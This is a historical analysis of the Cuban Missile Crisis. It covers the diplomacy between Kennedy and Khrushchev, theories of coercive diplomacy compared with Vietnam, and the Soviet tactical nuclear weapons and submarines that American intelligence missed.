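On 24 October U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, proposed that the Soviet Union suspend arms shipments to Cuba while the United States suspended the quarantine. Khrushchev accepted with conditions, but Kennedy refused because the plan ignored the missiles already on the island. The next day U Thant asked only that Soviet ships stay out of the interception area for a while and that American ships avoid confronting them. Both leaders agreed. This made a clash at sea less likely, but Soviet crews could keep working on the missile sites.

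On the 26th, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suggested a broader standstill. Work on the missile sites and arms shipments would stop, the United States would suspend the quarantine, and long negotiations would follow over the American bases in Italy and Turkey and a pledge not to invade Cuba. Nobody in the ExComm favoured a standstill, because more missiles were becoming operational each day.

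President Kennedy chose to increase the pressure gradually. Robert Kennedy recalls in *Thirteen Days* that the president increased low-level flights over Cuba from two a day to one every two hours. He had officials prepare to add petroleum to the list of banned goods and plan a civil government for Cuba after an invasion. He asked for the names of Cuban doctors in Miami and supervised the gathering of ships for a landing. McNamara passed on the military's warning to expect very heavy casualties. The president added that by the time American troops had fought their way to the missiles, the missiles would be pointing at the United States.

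Soviet leaders could not see all of this planning, but they could see the aircraft, ships and troops, and they could read the newspapers. Lincoln White, the State Department's press officer, reminded reporters that Kennedy had promised "further action" if work on the sites continued, and newspapers ran headlines saying that an invasion was imminent. Kennedy rebuked White for going beyond his instructions. Within a day he was joking that the mistake might have helped the Soviets understand how urgent the matter was.

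### Khrushchev's two letters

At about six that evening, a long private letter from Khrushchev reached the White House. He wrote emotionally about the two wars he had lived through and compared the crisis to a knotted rope that the two leaders would tighten by pulling. He also offered terms, writing that if Kennedy promised not to attack Cuba and lifted the quarantine, removing the missiles would become "an entirely different question". Robert Kennedy went home slightly optimistic.

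That afternoon Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy who used the name Fomin, had suggested similar terms to John Scali, a reporter for ABC News. Rusk sent Scali back to say that the United States was interested and that time was very short. Fursenko and Naftali (1995) re-examined the episode in *Using KGB Documents* and found no sign that the Kremlin had told Feklisov to make the offer, though historians had for years treated him as Khrushchev's messenger. The Americans may therefore have read Feklisov's own initiative as confirmation of Khrushchev's letter.

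On the morning of the 27th Khrushchev broadcast a stiffer letter. He would now remove the missiles from Cuba only if the United States removed its own from Turkey. He had added this demand himself and dictated the letter, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of notes for the 27th by Vladimir Malin, a senior party official who recorded meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee. Khrushchev had at first wanted the Americans out of bases in Pakistan as well. Robert Kennedy mistakenly thought the Soviet foreign ministry had written the letter, and others in the ExComm wrongly suspected that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev.

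The new demand was awkward because, as Kennedy told his advisers, reasonable people might well see it as an even trade. The Jupiter missiles were obsolete, and American submarines in the Mediterranean could protect Turkey better. But Turkey objected to losing the missiles, and other NATO governments would see the United States giving up an ally's weapons under threat. Kennedy thought these governments did not understand the danger of refusing the trade. If he bombed Cuba and the Soviet Union attacked Turkey in return, all of NATO would be at war.

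By then the Joint Chiefs were recommending an air strike on Monday the 29th and an invasion seven days later, as McNamara (2002) recalls in *Forty Years After 13 Days*. Soviet forces had shot down a U-2 that morning, and most of the advisers at first wanted to attack the anti-aircraft sites the next day, but Kennedy held back. He doubted that Khrushchev could retreat after making his demand in public. Llewellyn Thompson disagreed and thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from an invasion.

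The president therefore answered the first letter and left the second aside. He wrote that if the Soviet Union removed the weapons under United Nations supervision and sent no more, the United States would end the quarantine and give assurances that it would not invade Cuba.

### Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin

That evening Robert Kennedy took a copy of the letter to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. By his own account, he said the United States needed a commitment by the next day that the Soviets would remove the missiles, and that if they did not, "we would remove them". He added that this was a statement of fact and not an ultimatum.

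President Kennedy and a few advisers had decided that afternoon to promise privately to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, without telling the rest of the ExComm. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that this would take four or five months and that the United States could not say anything about it publicly. When Khrushchev put the understanding into a letter, Robert Kennedy returned it on 30 October, explaining that such a document could ruin his political career if it ever came out.

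The administration went on denying the deal. Rusk told American ambassadors there had been none, and McNamara told Congress the same. In 1989 Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days*, published after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted that he had cut Kennedy's explicit account of the promise from the book. Dobrynin's cable about the meeting became public in 1994. So for more than twenty years, most people who drew lessons from the crisis relied on a version in which Khrushchev had received much less.

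### From waiting to an ultimatum

The political scientist Alexander George used the crisis to distinguish two ways of pressuring an opponent. In his chapter in George, Hall and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), he calls the first "try-and-see". A government makes its demand, takes a limited step, and waits to see whether that is enough before doing more. In the second, an ultimatum, the government adds a time limit and a credible threat of punishment that the opponent could not easily bear. The ultimatum may be tacit, with the time limit or the threat understood but not formally declared.

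| | Speech of 22 October | 26 October | Evening of 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Remove the missiles | Stop work on the sites soon, then remove the missiles | Promise to remove the missiles |
| Time limit | None | Hints that only a few days remained | An answer the next day |
| Threat | Unspecified further action | Press reports of an invasion | The United States would remove the missiles itself |

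On 22 October Kennedy was clearly trying the quarantine and watching its effect. He warned of further action, but he also spoke of extending the quarantine to other goods and of many months of sacrifice ahead, so Khrushchev could reasonably expect a slow crisis. Kennedy even cut a passage from Stevenson's United Nations speech threatening a strike if the build-up continued.

George dates the shift to an ultimatum to the evening of 27 October and stresses that Kennedy improvised it. George thought the advisers had discussed an ultimatum only as a warning before an air strike, though later records show that McCone had wanted one alongside the blockade. Kennedy acted mainly because the Soviets had shot down a U-2. If they shot down another, he would find it hard to refuse a reprisal, and he feared he could not control what followed. George and colleagues note that this is odd, because a leader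 who fears losing control usually moves more slowly.

There is some doubt about how firm the ultimatum was, and the threat that reached Moscow was stronger than the president's intention to carry it out. In his cable, Dobrynin quoted Robert Kennedy as saying that the deadline was a request. The president had not decided what to do if Khrushchev refused, and McNamara had already told his deputy that he would recommend postponing the air strike and banning petroleum first. Rusk revealed in 1987 that the president had also prepared a fallback that evening. Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, would stand ready to have U Thant propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and the president could then accept.

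### Schelling on compellence

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why Kennedy's task was hard. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he distinguished deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, from compellence, which makes him act. A government that wants to deter can state its threat and wait, because the opponent has to make the next move. To compel, it usually has to start an action that hurts or endangers the opponent and continue until he gives way.

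Compellence therefore needs a deadline. Without one, the opponent can keep putting off compliance, but if the deadline is too short, he cannot comply even if he wants to. He also has to believe that the pressure will stop once he gives in, or he gains nothing by doing so. Giving in is also more humiliating than being deterred, because everyone can see a withdrawal, while a leader who is deterred can claim he never meant to act.

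The quarantine acted as a deterrent to ships at sea. Once the Navy was in place, a Soviet captain could challenge the line only by sailing into it, so Khrushchev had to risk starting a fight. With the missiles already in Cuba, Khrushchev could simply wait while more launchers became ready, and Kennedy had to find a further step. This difference in who had to act explains better than any difference in resolve why the quarantine stopped the shipments within hours but left the sites untouched.

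On the 27th Kennedy added two missing elements, a time limit that Khrushchev could meet with a simple announcement and an assurance against invasion that made complying worthwhile. Schelling also argued that a threat can work even when nobody would deliberately carry it out, if the crisis might get out of hand. Kennedy's indecision about the air strike therefore mattered less, because Khrushchev had to consider what might happen after another lost aircraft, whatever Kennedy intended.

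### Why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles

Historians have offered three main explanations for the withdrawal: the quarantine, the threat of attack, and the concessions. George had to guess at Soviet reasoning from the outside. He thought, for instance, that the Navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines on the 24th had probably persuaded Khrushchev to turn his ships around, but the order had gone out a day earlier. Malin's notes are short and often cryptic, but they let historians work out the sequence of Khrushchev's changes of mind.

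| Date | Khrushchev's position | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 October | Recalls the ships carrying missiles, keeps the missiles in Cuba | Kennedy announces the quarantine |
| 25 October | Talks of dismantling the missiles in return for a commitment from Kennedy | Quarantine in force, American forces on alert |
| 26 October | Offers removal for an end to the quarantine and a promise not to invade | Signs of an invasion growing |
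| 27 October | Adds the missiles in Turkey to his price | No American attack so far |
| 28 October | Accepts Kennedy's public terms | U-2 shot down, new warnings of attack, Kennedy's letter received |

In the entry for 25 October in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Malin notes "Dismantle the missile installations" under Khrushchev's name, followed by the start of a sentence about a commitment. Kennedy stepped up the pressure on the 26th and sent the ultimatum on the 27th, so neither can have given Khrushchev the idea of a trade. The notes support George's suspicion that Khrushchev opened the bargaining early without having firmly decided to end the crisis.

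The quarantine could have produced this first offer only indirectly, because it did no economic damage to Cuba in its first day and did not threaten anything the Soviets had already landed. It showed Khrushchev that Kennedy was prepared to act and that the rest of the Soviet force would not arrive. It also gave Khrushchev several days to think, and Kennedy the chance to find out that Khrushchev was willing to trade.

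There is more evidence that the threat of attack moved Khrushchev. The Presidium began discussing Cuba at ten on the evening of 22 October, Moscow time, about four hours before Kennedy spoke, and Malin's notes of the session include the conclusion that an attack on Cuba was being organised. By the 27th Khrushchev was less worried. In their later history of the crisis, *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), Fursenko and Naftali report that he doubted the Americans would dare to attack at that point. He increased his demands that day. He demanded less when he thought an attack was close and more when he thought it was not, as one would expect if fear of attack was driving him.

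By 28 October Soviet leaders again feared an American attack, and the Presidium returned to the question of how to respond. According to the editors' commentary on the Presidium notes at the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev probably assumed that Kennedy's patience had run out. On 4 November his envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, told Castro that on the morning of the 28th Moscow had received reliable reports of an American plan to destroy the launchers and then land troops. Castro's own warning that the attack would come within 24 hours arrived at the same time.

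Khrushchev told much the same story to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, in December, though he dated the alarming reports to 27 October and said the attack was two or three days away. Both men had reason to exaggerate. If an invasion had been imminent, withdrawing the missiles had saved Cuba, and nobody could call it a defeat. Malin's private notes are better evidence, and they support the main point.

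The public pledge not to invade Cuba also mattered. Khrushchev asked for it on 26 October, before Kennedy had offered it, and it let him claim that the missiles had served their purpose. Mikoyan used this argument with Castro, telling him that the missiles no longer deterred anyone once the Americans had found them, and that the United States had never before made such a promise.

The promise about the Jupiters probably came too late to cause the withdrawal. By the time Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy reached the Presidium meeting, Khrushchev had already told the members that the Soviet Union must retreat, according to Fursenko and Naftali's book. The promise may still have led him to answer sooner and made his decision easier to defend to his colleagues. He valued the promise enough to try to get it in writing.

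The threat of attack best explains why Khrushchev gave way on the 28th, and the no-invasion pledge let him do so on terms he had proposed himself. The quarantine alone would probably have left the MRBMs where they were. George noted that Khrushchev might have countered it by stopping work on the sites without dismantling anything, waiting for the pressure on Kennedy to ease, and then bargaining slowly for larger concessions. Instead he kept building, which preserved the main American reason for acting soon.

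### Checking that the weapons left

Khrushchev had not consulted Castro before deciding to withdraw the missiles. On 28 October Castro issued five demands and refused to let international inspectors into Cuba. Mikoyan spent three weeks in Havana trying to repair relations, but his talks with the Cuban leaders did not lead to an inspection. Zubok (1995), in *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*, treats the talks as a turning point in the Soviet-Cuban alliance.

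The Americans therefore had to check the withdrawal in ways that did not need Castro's permission. Officials had foreseen part of the problem, and a briefing paper of 26 October made photography the chief method and suggested moving the weapons away from their bases so that aircraft could see they were out of use. After the settlement, the Pentagon offered the United Nations an American reconnaissance plane painted with UN markings.

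The first pictures, from 29 October, showed that crews had begun to dismantle San Cristóbal 2, though some construction was still going on there, and nothing seemed to have changed at San Cristóbal 4. By 1 November dismantling was moving quickly at Guanajay. Soviet ships then carried the missiles home on their open decks. American warships and aircraft came close, and the Soviet crews pulled back the canvas covers so that observers could count the missiles. On 9 November, for example, the American ship *Vesole* drew alongside the *Volgoles*, which was leaving Cuba with missiles on board.

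Counting the missiles as they left Cuba could not establish how many had arrived. Observers counted 42 leaving, the number the Soviets had declared, but the Americans had no reliable total of their own to check this against. They could be more confident that the launch sites had been dismantled, because the sites were large and fixed.

Kennedy kept the quarantine in place during the withdrawal, and most of the argument in November was about the Il-28 bombers. In October he had thought the United States could tolerate them. But his proclamation listed bomber aircraft, and Khrushchev had promised on 28 October to remove the arms "which you described as offensive". American officials held him to that phrase. Khrushchev resisted until mid-November, then gave in, partly because he was tired of arguing with Castro.

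On 20 November Kennedy announced that the bombers would leave within thirty days and lifted the quarantine. Because nobody had inspected the sites on the ground, he did not give the formal pledge described in his letter. He said there would be peace in the Caribbean if the offensive weapons stayed out under adequate verification and Cuba did not export revolution by force. The Jupiters left Turkey by the following April.

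The same day, the Soviet defence minister ordered 98 tactical nuclear warheads home from Cuba. American officials had not asked for their removal because they did not know the warheads were there. According to the documents published with McNamara's article, the order covered six bombs, 12 warheads for short-range rockets and 80 for cruise missiles. Photography had worked well for twenty-metre missiles at sites analysts already knew, but it had missed these smaller weapons, which nobody had thought to look for.

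### The failure against North Vietnam

The settlement left many American officials confident that they could use force in measured amounts. Nathan (1992), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, quotes McNamara as saying afterwards that there was no longer any such thing as strategy, "only crisis management". Nathan argues that the crisis seemed to prove that states could use limited force to communicate when bargaining. This belief rested partly on the public version of the crisis, which left out the promise about the Jupiters. Lyndon Johnson, who became president in 1963, had not been among the few who knew of it.

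In March 1965 Johnson began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign intended to make North Vietnam stop supporting the war against South Vietnam. American aircraft first struck a limited set of targets, mostly in the southern part of North Vietnam, and moved north over the following months. Johnson stopped the bombing several times to invite talks. North Vietnam sent more soldiers south, and the campaign had not achieved its aim when it ended in the autumn of 1968.

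The main objection to graduated response is that it starts too slowly. Many American commanders blamed the slow start in Vietnam for giving the North Vietnamese time to disperse supplies and build air defences, and for suggesting that Johnson was reluctant to go further. They had wanted to strike hard at the outset. Taylor and LeMay had made similar arguments about Cuba.

George did not think speed was the deciding factor. A government can escalate quickly without saying what it wants, by when, and what will happen otherwise, or it can begin slowly and end with an ultimatum, as Kennedy did. In the last chapter of the 1971 book, George listed eight conditions that favour success. The assessments below apply them to both cases.

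| George's condition | Cuba, 1962 | North Vietnam, from 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong American motivation | Yes | Yes, enough to send several hundred thousand troops |
| Opponent cares less about the issue | Yes, since Khrushchev could give up the missiles and keep his ally | No, since Hanoi was fighting to unify its own country |
| Clear American objective | Yes, apart from the bombers | Partly, because aims ranged from ending infiltration to preserving South Vietnam |
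| Sense of urgency | Yes, as launchers were becoming ready | Washington felt it, but Hanoi faced no date for compliance |
| Domestic support | Strong | Adequate at first, then declining |
| Usable military options | Yes, with superior forces close to Cuba | Limited, because invading the North might bring in China |
| Opponent fears escalation | Yes, including nuclear war | Not enough to change policy |
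| Clear terms of settlement | Yes, by 27 October | No, the two sides disagreed over who should govern the South |

The second condition probably mattered most. Kennedy asked Khrushchev to take back weapons that had been in Cuba for about six weeks, whereas Johnson asked Hanoi to give up a war that its leaders saw as the completion of their revolution. A heavier first attack would have made refusal more harmful to Hanoi, but not made compliance much more acceptable. By the time Hanoi signed an agreement in January 1973, the United States had dropped its demand that North Vietnamese troops leave the South.

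Compliance was also easier to verify in Cuba than in Vietnam. American aircraft could photograph a missile site and see whether crews were taking it apart. It was much harder to tell whether Hanoi had stopped sending men and supplies along jungle trails, so even an offer to comply would have been difficult to confirm and reward. George and colleagues also warn that an acceptable offer can come too late, after military action has hardened the opponent. Kennedy made his offer before any American bombs had fallen, whereas Johnson publicly proposed talks and regional development aid in April 1965, when the bombing was already under way.

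The commanders' complaint is still partly justified, because gradual bombing did allow Hanoi to adapt, just as the quarantine allowed Soviet crews to finish their launchers. But Vietnam does not show that a sudden attack would have succeeded.

### How far one success can be trusted

George drew his conditions from Laos in 1961, Cuba and Vietnam. He knew how the Cuban and Vietnamese cases had ended, so it is not surprising that his conditions fit them. Some of the conditions are also hard to judge in advance, because the best evidence that an opponent fears escalation is often that he gives way. On the afternoon of 27 October, Kennedy had all the American government's intelligence available to him and still thought Khrushchev would not take the missiles out.

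The Cuban case shows that the method can work. The United States began with a limited measure when part of the time before its deadline had already passed, and the Soviet Union gave up the weapons without a war. Anyone who claims that only an immediate attack can remove a capability that is nearly ready has to account for this. Acheson answered that Kennedy had been "phenomenally lucky" and that Khrushchev had lost his nerve. George replied that Acheson had ignored both the ultimatum and the concessions, though he agreed that luck had played some part.

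The success in Cuba cannot by itself show how often coercive diplomacy works. In a second edition in 1994, George and Simons examined seven attempts and counted only Laos and Cuba as clear successes. They did not choose the seven at random, so two in seven is not a general success rate, but it is a reason not to treat Cuba as typical.

The case also cannot show which part of Kennedy's policy was essential, because the quarantine, the invasion preparations and the offers all reached Khrushchev within six days. Malin's notes help with the order of events, but they cannot show whether Khrushchev would have accepted the same pledge on 28 October if no invasion force had been gathering in Florida.

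## Allowing for what intelligence had missed

Kennedy's advisers found most of the MRBMs in Cuba, but they missed more than four-fifths of the Soviet troops and all of the nuclear warheads. Of the 158 warheads, 98 were for tactical weapons, short-range arms for use against forces in battle. In November 1962 some American officials suspected that a few of these might have reached the island, but they learned for certain only thirty years later.

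### What Washington believed and what was there

| | What American officials believed | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| MRBMs | 33 located by 22 October | 42, including six for training |
| Soviet personnel | 6,000 to 8,000 on 20 October | About 43,000 |
| Nuclear warheads in Cuba | None confirmed | 158 |
| Tactical warheads among them | Discounted in October, thought possible in November | 98 |
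| Nuclear torpedoes on submarines nearby | None known | 4 |

The missile count was the most accurate, because an MRBM was about twenty metres long and needed launchers, fuel trucks and open ground. Troops were much harder to count from the air, and the actual number was five to seven times McNamara's figure of 20 October. He had used such figures to judge how many Russians an air strike would kill and how much resistance a landing would meet.

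Analysts assumed that warheads might be in Cuba, but according to Norris, some of their superiors, including McNamara, thought the warheads had not arrived. Michael Dobbs later went through the reconnaissance photographs and established that American intelligence never identified the bunkers where the Soviets stored the warheads. Inspectors might not have found them either. Mikoyan told Castro in November that even on the ground it was "practically impossible to find the warheads".

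The total of 158 includes the warheads on the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was in port but still loaded when the quarantine took effect. Of the tactical warheads, 54 were already ashore and the other 44 were on the ship. Soviet troops unloaded those 44 on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). This increased the number of tactical warheads on land by about 80 per cent during the most dangerous days of the crisis, and the Navy could not prevent it because the ship was already past the line.

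### The tactical weapons

Soviet planners included tactical weapons from the start. The plan the General Staff gave the Presidium on 24 May provided 16 cruise missile launchers, with five nuclear warheads for each. On 6 September, two days after Kennedy publicly warned against offensive weapons in Cuba, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed adding Luna rockets, nuclear bombs for Il-28 aircraft, and 18 R-11Ms, early Scud missiles with a range of 150 kilometres. Khrushchev approved the rockets and the bombs the next day but refused the R-11Ms.

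| Weapon | Warheads | Probable use | What American analysts made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKR-1, a land-based cruise missile with a range of about 180 kilometres | 80 | Against a landing force and the American base at Guantánamo | Mistook it for the Sopka, a coastal-defence missile with a conventional warhead |
| Luna, a battlefield rocket that NATO called the Frog | 12 | Against troops who had come ashore | Recognised it on 25 October but found no warheads |
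| Bombs for specially fitted Il-28 aircraft | 6 | Probably against ships and troops beyond the reach of the rockets | Found the aircraft but no nuclear bombs |

The mistake about the FKR-1 was the most serious, because four-fifths of the tactical warheads were for that missile. Some FKR-1s were 15 miles from Guantánamo, where the United States was reinforcing its garrison. An officer who believed they were Sopkas would have expected them to threaten ships with conventional explosives, and would have had no reason to think they might destroy the base in the first hours of an invasion.

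American analysts understood the Luna better. They knew it could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's 29 October report on Soviet forces in Cuba listed the rocket without discussing which kind was there. Taylor raised the question with the president in a memorandum of 2 November, which the National Security Archive released in 2012. He called the invasion plans "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used nuclear weapons. He and McCone thought it possible that the Lunas had nuclear warheads, and Taylor suggested that the Cubans might control them. By 14 November the intelligence agency had counted a Luna battalion with two launchers and 8 to 20 missiles and credited the Soviet units with "a possible nuclear capability", but it still missed the FKR-1s.

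American officials therefore had a reasonable suspicion about the smaller part of the tactical force, but too late to affect the choice of the quarantine. Proof came in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, described the weapons at a conference in Havana. McNamara was there, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations he had to hold on to a table to steady himself.

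The settlement of 28 October did not cover these weapons, and the Soviet government at first intended to leave them in Cuba. On 8 November Mikoyan proposed that Soviet specialists train the Cubans and gradually hand over all the remaining arms. His telegram does not mention nuclear weapons, as Savranskaya points out in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Cuba*, and it is uncertain whether he meant to include them. Norris thinks the plan would eventually have made Cuba the first nuclear power in Latin America.

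Castro's behaviour changed Mikoyan's mind. On 15 November, without consulting the Soviets, Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. He also wrote to his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On the 22nd Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which Mikoyan had probably invented, prohibited giving nuclear weapons to other countries. Castro replied that the Americans did not know about the weapons and that the Cubans could hide them in caves, but Mikoyan refused.

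Historians long dated the order to withdraw the warheads to 20 November, the day Kennedy lifted the quarantine, because a cable from Malinovsky carries that date. The National Security Archive's editors suspect that the cable was a draft or that someone copied the date wrongly, since Mikoyan's exchanges with Moscow place the decision on the 21st and 22nd. Troops began moving the warheads to the port of Mariel on 25 November. The *Arkhangelsk* left with all 98 on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying.

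### Who could order their use

Gribkov told the Havana conference that Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons if American forces landed. If he was right, a few officers on the island could have started a nuclear war without asking Moscow. Historians have argued about the claim ever since, mainly over four documents.

| Date in 1962 | Document | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
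| 8 September | Draft order letting the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliev, use tactical nuclear weapons if attacked and cut off from Moscow | Malinovsky never signed it |
| 22 October | Cable telling Pliev to prepare to repel an invasion, but without the missile division or any nuclear warheads | Sent |
| 26 October | Pliev's request to move warheads closer to their missiles and to prepare tactical missiles for launch | Moscow refused |
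| 27 October | Cable prohibiting Pliev from using tactical nuclear weapons without an order from Moscow | Sent |

Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, has been Gribkov's main critic. He discussed Soviet command authority in Hershberg's *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3* (1993), a journal on newly opened communist archives. James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch, who had studied the crisis through conferences with its participants, replied in the same issue, asking in their title how anyone could revise an orthodoxy that did not exist.

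Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, argues that Pliev never had authority to use any nuclear weapons. Malinovsky considered granting it for tactical missiles, but only if Pliev lost contact with Moscow and could not stop an invasion by other means, and he did not sign the order. Kramer also stresses that Pliev asked for more authority on 26 October, which would have been unnecessary if he already had permission.

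The other side relies on Soviet officers' recollections. Gribkov said that Malinovsky gave the authorisation orally before the commanders left for Cuba, and that the unsigned draft recorded what he had told them. Several other veterans later said the same. The National Security Archive's editors find indirect support in the cable of 27 October, because Moscow was unlikely to send such a strict prohibition unless it feared that officers thought they could act on their own.

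That inference is weaker than it looks. Savranskaya quotes the cable as "categorically confirming" that Pliev could not use the weapons, so Malinovsky was probably repeating an existing rule. He had reason to repeat it because Soviet officers had just shot down an American aircraft without permission. The cable does show that he was not confident of his control.

Norris's account would reconcile much of the evidence. He accepts that Pliev had authority to use tactical weapons if the Americans landed and he lost touch with Moscow, but says that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech. This fits the cables and the veterans' memories, though not Kramer's reading of the unsigned order. Nobody has produced a document showing what Malinovsky told the commanders before they sailed, so their authority before 22 October remains in doubt. After that date, the written orders all withhold authority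 to use the weapons without Moscow's permission, so the Council on Foreign Relations goes too far in saying that the commanders needed none.

Historians disagree less about whether Pliev's officers could physically have fired the weapons. According to Kramer, the nuclear weapons in Cuba had no technical locks. The National Security Archive's editors believe that crews needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles, but they agree that the tactical weapons had no such protection. The safeguards were orders, the storage of warheads apart from the missiles, and the number of soldiers who would have had to cooperate.

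These safeguards were already under strain on 26 October, when Pliev told Moscow he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles and asked for approval. Moscow refused at once. But according to Statsenko's report, a convoy took warheads to Sidorov's regiment that night, so at least some had apparently started moving before the refusal arrived or despite it.

Even if Pliev had no authority to use tactical nuclear weapons on his own, Khrushchev might have ordered their use. According to Malin's notes of the Presidium meeting on 22 October, Khrushchev told his colleagues to make every effort not to use atomic weapons at first, but he was prepared to use the tactical ones if the Americans landed. The long-range missiles would wait for further instructions. He had become more cautious by the 27th.

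### Submarines and aircraft during the quarantine

The quarantine kept American troops away from the weapons on the island, but it brought the two navies into contact at sea. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American officers were eager to find the submarines and did not know about the torpedoes.

Kennedy worried about this part of the operation more than his commanders did. On 23 October he telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks meant to force submarines to the surface. After McNamara spoke to him, he allowed "noise type" attacks with practice charges, according to military aides' journals that the National Security Archive published. Admiral Ricketts had recommended these as the most practical way to signal a submerged crew. The Navy sent all countries a description of the signals on the 24th, but a submarine captain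 could act on it only if his own headquarters managed to pass it on.

Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, reconstructs the Soviet submarines' voyage from interviews with sailors and records from both countries. She concludes that broken equipment and unreliable radio links may more than once have led captains to consider using nuclear torpedoes. The boats were designed for northern waters, and the heat inside them was extreme. American ships and aircraft kept forcing them to stay under until their batteries ran down.

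The best-known incident happened on 27 October, when American destroyers dropped practice charges around the submarine B-59. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that it sounded as if someone were hitting an oil drum with a sledgehammer while the crew sat inside. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have broken out and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a fellow officer, calmed him, and the submarine surfaced.

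The evidence for this famous story is weaker than many popular accounts suggest, in which Arkhipov alone saves the world by voting against firing. Orlov spoke forty years after the event, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself described a frightening moment after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired past it. It is well established that an exhausted crew with a nuclear weapon was under pressure from sailors who thought they were sending a harmless signal. How close Savitsky came to ordering the crew to fire is uncertain.

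Two U-2 flights went wrong on the same day. Major Rudolf Anderson was photographing Cuba when a Soviet anti-aircraft missile destroyed his plane and killed him. The rules allowed Soviet crews to fire only at attacking aircraft, and nobody in Moscow had approved the shot. According to Kramer, Khrushchev mistakenly thought Castro had ordered it. Kennedy's advisers had to consider whether the Soviet leadership had decided to escalate.

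The Pentagon had a plan for retaliating against such an attack, but Kennedy waited. Anderson's death also affects the argument about nuclear authority, because it shows that Soviet officers in Cuba exceeded their orders when they thought an attack was close. The comparison is not exact, because firing an anti-aircraft missile is easier than fetching a nuclear warhead from a depot and fitting it.

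The other U-2 had taken off from Alaska and strayed over Soviet territory by accident. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off to escort it home, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The U-2 returned safely. In his letter of 28 October, Khrushchev pointed out that his forces could have mistaken the plane for an attacking bomber.

The aircraft over Alaska had no part in the quarantine, but the accompanying alert made its flight more dangerous. General LeMay had proposed raising the readiness of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American long-range bombers and missiles. Taylor timed the highest stage of the alert for the start of enforcement on the 24th. The command went to Defcon 2, one step below nuclear war, for the only time in the Cold War. The next day Kennedy allowed American commanders in Europe to load hydrogen bombs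 on aircraft ready for quick take-off, a step Gilpatric had refused three days earlier.

Officials tried to remove some of the risks. On 22 October Kennedy ordered that nobody fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, even if they came under attack. On the 23rd a State Department official had the launch of a Thor-Delta rocket in Florida postponed because it would fly towards the Soviet Union at a very tense moment. The rocket went up on the 27th instead, when tensions were even higher.

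The sociologist Glaeser sees a common cause behind such incidents. When armed forces leave their peacetime routines and deploy for a crisis, political leaders quickly find them harder to control, yet each leader still believes that his opponent fully controls his forces. An American president may then mistake a local Soviet officer's decision for a message from Moscow. Kennedy's close supervision of the destroyers reduced the problem among surface ships, but he could not supervise a Soviet submarine captain or an American pilot who had lost his way.

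### The options reconsidered

The main hidden danger of an air strike was that it would probably have led to a landing, as Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all expected. A landing, unlike the strike itself, would have put American troops within range of the Lunas. A strike would also have killed more Soviet soldiers than the planners supposed, because there were several times as many on the island as they thought. The strike plans did not treat the FKR-1s as nuclear weapons, so pilots might have left many of them undamaged close to Guantánamo. Bombing could also easily have cut Pliev's communications with Moscow, the situation that Malinovsky's unsigned order covered.

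Sweeney and Taylor recommended attacking on the morning of Monday 22 October, which would have been before Moscow sent its first cable excluding nuclear weapons from the defence of Cuba. That cable came out of a Presidium meeting that did not begin until Monday afternoon, Washington time. When the bombs fell, Pliev's latest guidance on nuclear weapons would have been whatever Malinovsky had told him in the summer, and 54 tactical warheads were already on land.

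By Monday the 29th, the date the Joint Chiefs later proposed, Moscow had improved its control over the nuclear weapons by giving Pliev clear orders not to use them without its permission. But he also had more of them, with all 98 tactical warheads now ashore, and his soldiers had been expecting an attack for a week.

American analysts still hoped that the Soviets would limit their response. On 27 October Sherman Kent, whose board had wrongly predicted in September that there would be no missiles, thought Moscow expected a strike and wanted to avoid having to respond. If it did respond, he thought it would probably try to keep the conflict from growing. He was less confident about Castro, whom the Soviets would find hard to restrain. Malin's notes suggest that Kent had judged Khrushchev's wishes fairly well. But Kent, like everyone else in Washington, did not know about the Soviet force's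 most dangerous weapons.

An invasion would have been far worse than its supporters thought. Taylor expected about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if nobody used nuclear weapons, and admitted that he had no experience from which to estimate casualties if somebody did. In that case, he wrote, the United States would "respond at once in overwhelming nuclear force against military targets". Many of those targets were in western Cuba, and the wind could have carried fallout from there over Havana and on to Florida.

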